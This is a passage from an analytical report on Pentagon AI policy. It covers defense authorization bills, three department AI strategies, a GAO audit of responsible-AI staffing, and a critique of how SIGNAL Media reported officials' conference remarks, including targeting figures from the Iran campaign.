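The critics have the stronger case about what the law will change soon. In the three sections above, Congress told the Pentagon to create bodies, write standards and report back, but did not ban any military use of AI. The department will also assess its own systems against a framework written by its own team, and it has until 2028 to finish. Supporters can fairly answer that nobody can enforce a standard before it exists, and that reports to Congress give lawmakers information they can act on. Signal's story quotes neither side, so its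 readers would not learn of the disagreement from it.

### The 2027 bill

Congress had not finished the 2027 act by mid-November 2026, and searches found no report that it had become law by December 5. On July 14, Senate leaders won only 50 of the 60 votes they needed to take up the Senate's bill. Democrats blocked it over the administration's handling of the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026). The House passed its version on July 22 by 216 votes to 212, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026).

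The House made a compromise harder by attaching a voter identification bill. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that Senate Republican leaders had already said they lacked the votes for it. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing the House's text with the Senate committee's in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. On November 12, Democrats were trying to remove a measure on military technology cooperation with Israel, according to *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill* (Ioanes, 2026). Five days later, the columnist Tiahrt (2026) urged Congress in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* to pass the act without new export controls on AI chips.

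Defense acts are often late. The Congressional Research Service calculated that since fiscal year 1977 they have become law an average of 45 days after the fiscal year began, or about mid-November. The 2026 act took 78 days. The current bill has a firmer deadline, because unfinished bills die when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

Several AI proposals depend on the outcome, including one from the House committee to extend the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons to AI that helps plan missions and choose targets. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called that a "big change." Trump had separately used NSPM-11 to order an update of the same directive, so the Pentagon could have to revise it twice.

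A House subcommittee proposed a program for reporting and fixing AI failures and vulnerabilities across the Defense Department. The law firm Wiley, in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), called it the first of its kind but found many details vague. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that some senators wanted to use the defense bill to exempt AI companies from parts of antitrust law.

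## Conference reports on the Pentagon's AI strategies

The Pentagon has issued three department-wide AI strategies since 2018. The Signal conference reports found in searches seldom discuss them directly, so readers need other sources to learn what each strategy contains.

### The 2018 strategy and JAIC

The Pentagon's first AI strategy, from 2018, is classified, but the department published a summary in February 2019. The strategy's main aim was to move AI from research projects into regular military use. The summary also committed the department to leading in military ethics and AI safety, which it treated as part of adopting AI rather than a reason to delay it.

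The office responsible was the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which opened in June 2018. Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan became its first director around the start of 2019. His March 2019 testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives* (Shanahan, 2019), called the center the focal point of the strategy, according to a summary from Air University, which educates Air Force officers.

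At an AFCEA event held while the center was still new, Shanahan complained that the department had too many AI pilots and prototypes that never reached operational use. Doubleday (2020), in *Pentagon's Joint AI Center director calls for independent buying authority*, reported that he told an AFCEA webinar on May 21, 2020, that the center needed its own buying authority because going through other organizations was too slow. Defense Daily's *JAIC Director Places Battlefield AI As Top Priority* appears to cover the same event. Shanahan had just awarded the center's largest contract to date, to the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, and made tools for combat his priority for the next year.

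Congress gave the center's director those buying powers in the 2021 defense act, a little over seven months after the webinar. A contractor who listened to Shanahan would have had early notice of the change. However, the accounts found in searches came from other trade publications, not Signal.

The same thing happened with TechNet Cyber in May 2019, where JAIC's chief scientist, Jill Crisman, spoke. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DOD's New AI Center Ramps Up* (2019) reports that the center was starting work on cybersecurity and on software that automates repetitive office tasks. SIGNAL Media's *TechNet Cyber 2019* (2019) lists eight Signal stories from the conference. None of the headlines mentions JAIC, though an article may.

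SIGNAL Media's *The Dark Art of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), one of the eight, covers a conversation between an IBM executive and a technology director from Carnegie Mellon University. It reports that experts agree artificial intelligence is the technology most critical to national security. The opening sentence mistakenly has "artificial intelligence" in place of "national security", but the next sentence makes the intended meaning clear.

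### The 2023 strategy and the CDAO

In December 2021 the deputy defense secretary created the post of chief digital and AI officer to unite the department's work on data, analytics and AI, as Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* explains. A memo that year also put the officer in charge of the Defense Digital Service, previously a separate team (Congressional Research Service, 2025). JAIC closed in 2022, and the officer's organization, the CDAO, took over its role.

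The Pentagon released its second strategy on November 2, 2023, three days after President Biden signed his executive order on AI. Demarest (2023), in *Pentagon debuts new data and AI strategy after Biden's executive order*, noted that the department had only recently set up its structures for governing data and AI. The strategy focused on improving the quality of the department's data for use by analysts and AI systems. Each service and agency was to carry it out according to its own assessment of its readiness.

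On risk, the 2023 strategy called for adopting AI rapidly and responsibly. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had earlier asked the Pentagon to make its AI strategies more complete. The GAO decided that the new strategy and its guidance met that request, partly because they included principles from its own accountability framework. This finding was based on the documents and did not show that the services were following them.

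SIGNAL Media's *Defending Against Adversarial AI Capabilities* (2023), a report from that year's TechNet Cyber, helps explain the emphasis on data. Wendell Foster, an executive at the headquarters that defended the Pentagon's networks, said there were still "a few steps to consider" before the department could use AI for cybersecurity at scale. He said it had made progress on handling its data but had much left to do. Signal wrote that the progress was in "censoring" data, but Foster almost certainly meant collecting it with sensors.

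The CDAO's first head, Craig Martell, left in April 2024. SIGNAL Media's *Radha Plumb To Head DoD's AI Office* quotes the defense secretary's praise for his successor, then reports that the department "offered no explanation for the change" and that Martell's office declined to comment when Signal asked. Signal reported this even though it depends on access to the same officials and Plumb had spoken at an AFCEA conference that week.

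The article is less helpful about the policy Plumb would take over. It mentions that Martell's office had concentrated on preparing data for use but omits the strategy the Pentagon had published on this subject five months earlier.

### The January 2026 strategy

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued the third strategy as a memorandum in January 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit published that October, describes how he put speed first, set new timelines and called for an "AI first" fighting force on a wartime footing. Much of the work falls to seven "pace-setting projects", including Swarm Forge, which tests new ways of fighting with AI, and GenAI.mil, a website that gives the department's staff access to commercial AI models.

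The CDAO is still the main office responsible for AI, but it has moved down the hierarchy. Its head reported to the deputy defense secretary until August 2025, when the department reassigned the office to the under secretary for research and engineering.

Hegseth also changed what the Pentagon means by "responsible AI". The department had adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020 and in 2022 had written a plan for applying them. In both, the term meant making systems safe and trustworthy. In the 2026 memorandum, it means using models free from company policies that might limit lawful military uses. Hegseth also made a model's "objectivity" a primary criterion for buying it. His dispute with Anthropic, which wanted to keep limits on military uses, broke out the following month. An official quoted in a 2026 conference report as promising responsible AI may therefore not mean what an official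 meant by it in 2023.

Signal's articles on Stanton's speech in June and Stanley's panel in August do not mention the new strategy, although Stanley talked at some length about GenAI.mil.

### Stanton's appeal to contractors

Lt. Gen. Paul Stanton directs the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the Pentagon's communications and computing. He also commands the organization that defends its networks. In his TechNet Cyber speech on June 2, 2026, he said that when someone discovers a software flaw, engineers must change the code, turn the change into a patch or a new setting, and install it across the department's entire network. Frontier models can find and exploit flaws quickly, so defenders have less time to do this.

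"We cannot do that," Stanton said. SIGNAL Media explains that he was talking about his own team, and that he then gestured at the room and said, "We can." A reporter who had only a transcript would have missed the gesture and might have mistaken the first sentence for an admission that the Pentagon is unable to protect its networks.

The article does not report how long a repair takes now, how fast it would have to be, or which step causes the most delay. Stanton's audience included companies that sell cybersecurity products, and his answer was that they should work more closely with the government. Signal put that answer in its headline and did not quote anyone who might have offered a different one. Even its definition of a frontier model comes from Nvidia, whose chips developers use to train such models.

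*DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era* (Harper, 2026) quotes a later warning from Stanton, made in November, that the department won't be able to move fast enough "if we don't standardize our architecture". Part of the difficulty therefore lies in how the Pentagon has built its own networks, which more help from vendors would not fix. Stanton may have made the same point in June, but Signal's article emphasizes partnerships.

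### Stanley's targeting figures

Cameron Stanley, the head of the CDAO, spoke at the August 26–27, 2026, Intelligence and National Security Summit, according to SIGNAL Media's *2026 Intelligence & National Security Summit Coverage* (2026). AFCEA's article on his panel opens with his comparison of Army doctrine and Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran.

Stanley said the Army's training center at Fort Sill teaches that one fire support coordination cell, a group of staff who match targets with available weapons, can handle about 13 to 14 targets a day. Signal calls it a "core-level" cell, probably a mishearing of "corps-level". A corps is a large Army formation made up of several divisions. In Epic Fury, Stanley said, the military handled "more than 1,000 a day, I mean 13,000 in 38 days."

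These two figures for the campaign do not match. A total of 13,000 targets over 38 days averages about 342 a day, not 1,000. The words "I mean" suggest that Stanley was correcting himself, in which case the first figure can be ignored, but he may instead have been describing the busiest days. Signal printed the sentence without comment.

The comparison with doctrine is a bigger problem because the doctrinal rate is for a single cell, while the 13,000 targets are for a whole campaign, and Signal does not report how many cells took part. An average of 342 targets a day is about 25 times the rate Stanley gave for one cell, and 1,000 a day would be about 74 times that rate. The table shows how much the comparison depends on the number of cells, using the average of 342 targets a day and a doctrinal rate of 13.5.

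| Cells at work | Targets per cell per day | Multiple of the doctrinal rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 342 | 25 |
| 5 | 68 | 5 |
| 10 | 34 | 2.5 |
| 25 | 14 | 1 |

If there were 25 cells, they could have reached the total without AI by working at the rate Fort Sill teaches. If there were only five, each worked at about five times that rate. AI could explain the difference, but so could more staff, more aircraft or a longer list of targets prepared before the war.

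It is also unclear what Stanley was counting. He gave the doctrinal rate in targets but the campaign's total in "tactical fires missions". If forces attacked some targets more than once and counted each attack as a mission, they hit fewer than 13,000 separate targets.

According to the article, the Pentagon's AI chief publicly gave the campaign's total as 13,000 targets in 38 days and credited digital tools with much of the pace. The article does not show that AI made targeting 25 times faster, let alone 74 times. The figures also don't measure accuracy, civilian deaths or how carefully people checked each target. The average of 342 targets a day is about one every four minutes, but many people work in parallel, so they could have spent much longer on any one target.

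Signal could have settled much of this by asking about the number of cells and the busiest day. Instead, it moved on to Stanley, who attributed "the success of the mission" to staff having rethought their approach around digital tools.

### Plans and admissions

The rest of the article shows why conferences are worth reporting on, because Stanley gave details that a strategy document would be unlikely to contain. GenAI.mil offered Google's Gemini at the time, and he said that Grok and ChatGPT would follow "very, very soon". That spring, his office had taken over Maven, a system that uses AI to pick out objects in images and video, and it planned to extend Maven to more of the military. It was also setting up what he called an AI arsenal, which would provide the capacity to process large amounts of data with frontier models. Companies that sell AI or computing to the Pentagon could use these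 details to plan.

Stanley was also frank about staffing. He said skilled young people doing the same work as contractors see little reason to become government employees, and "the mission only goes so far" in persuading them. His "absolutely terrifying" remark was just as candid but less informative, because Signal presents it as a comment on the department's digital architecture and AI without reporting what was missing or what frightened him.

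Officials who speak at other organizations' events also tend to cite figures that listeners cannot easily check. Stanley appeared in September at DefenseTalks, DefenseScoop's own conference. Harper (2026) covered it for the site in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, taking the headline from an official's count of Maven users. That count measures how widely the military has distributed the system, not how well it works.

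Fortune (2026) quotes a Pentagon official named Michael making a similar claim about generative AI, that it could draft a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200. He did not mention how long someone would need to check the draft. The claim matters because Congress relies on such reports, including the one due from the AI Futures Steering Committee, to oversee the Pentagon's use of AI.

### The auditors' findings

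On October 14, 2026, seven weeks after Stanley's panel, the GAO published its audit of responsible AI at the Pentagon. A division of Stanley's office handles responsible AI. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reports that the division had filled three of its ten authorized posts as of February 2026. Of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI, 29 were still incomplete in April 2026.

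A council that was supposed to coordinate this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told the auditors that other priorities, such as writing guidance on generative AI, had taken precedence. The GAO recommended that the CDAO deal with the staffing problem and define the council's responsibilities and how often it should meet.

Signal's reporter could not have cited the audit, which did not yet exist. But the vacancies dated from at least February, and Stanley had brought up recruitment himself, so someone could have asked him how many people in his office worked on responsible AI. Signal paraphrases him as saying only that the office had reorganized to meet its "ambitious AI goals".

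The audit provides only limited evidence about the war. The 2022 plan leaves most of the practical work to the military services and other parts of the department, so seven empty posts in one division do not prove that nobody tested the targeting tools used against Iran. The auditors also measured progress against a plan written before Hegseth changed the meaning of responsible AI. Still, the division's job includes assessing, testing and monitoring AI, and the department left it short of staff while pressing everyone to adopt the technology faster.

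Some press reports on AI in the war go no further than Signal's. Seck (2026), in *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury*, relays praise for the tool from Lt. Gen. Michael Conley, who leads the Air Force's special operations command. By contrast, a September 2026 Military Times article that Oliverio links to includes critics who warn that AI may select targets faster than people can authenticate them. Stanley's figures bear directly on that warning, but Signal quotes nobody who raised it. The panel also included the head of an AI company, Shaun Modi of Capitol AI, but Signal does not quote him.
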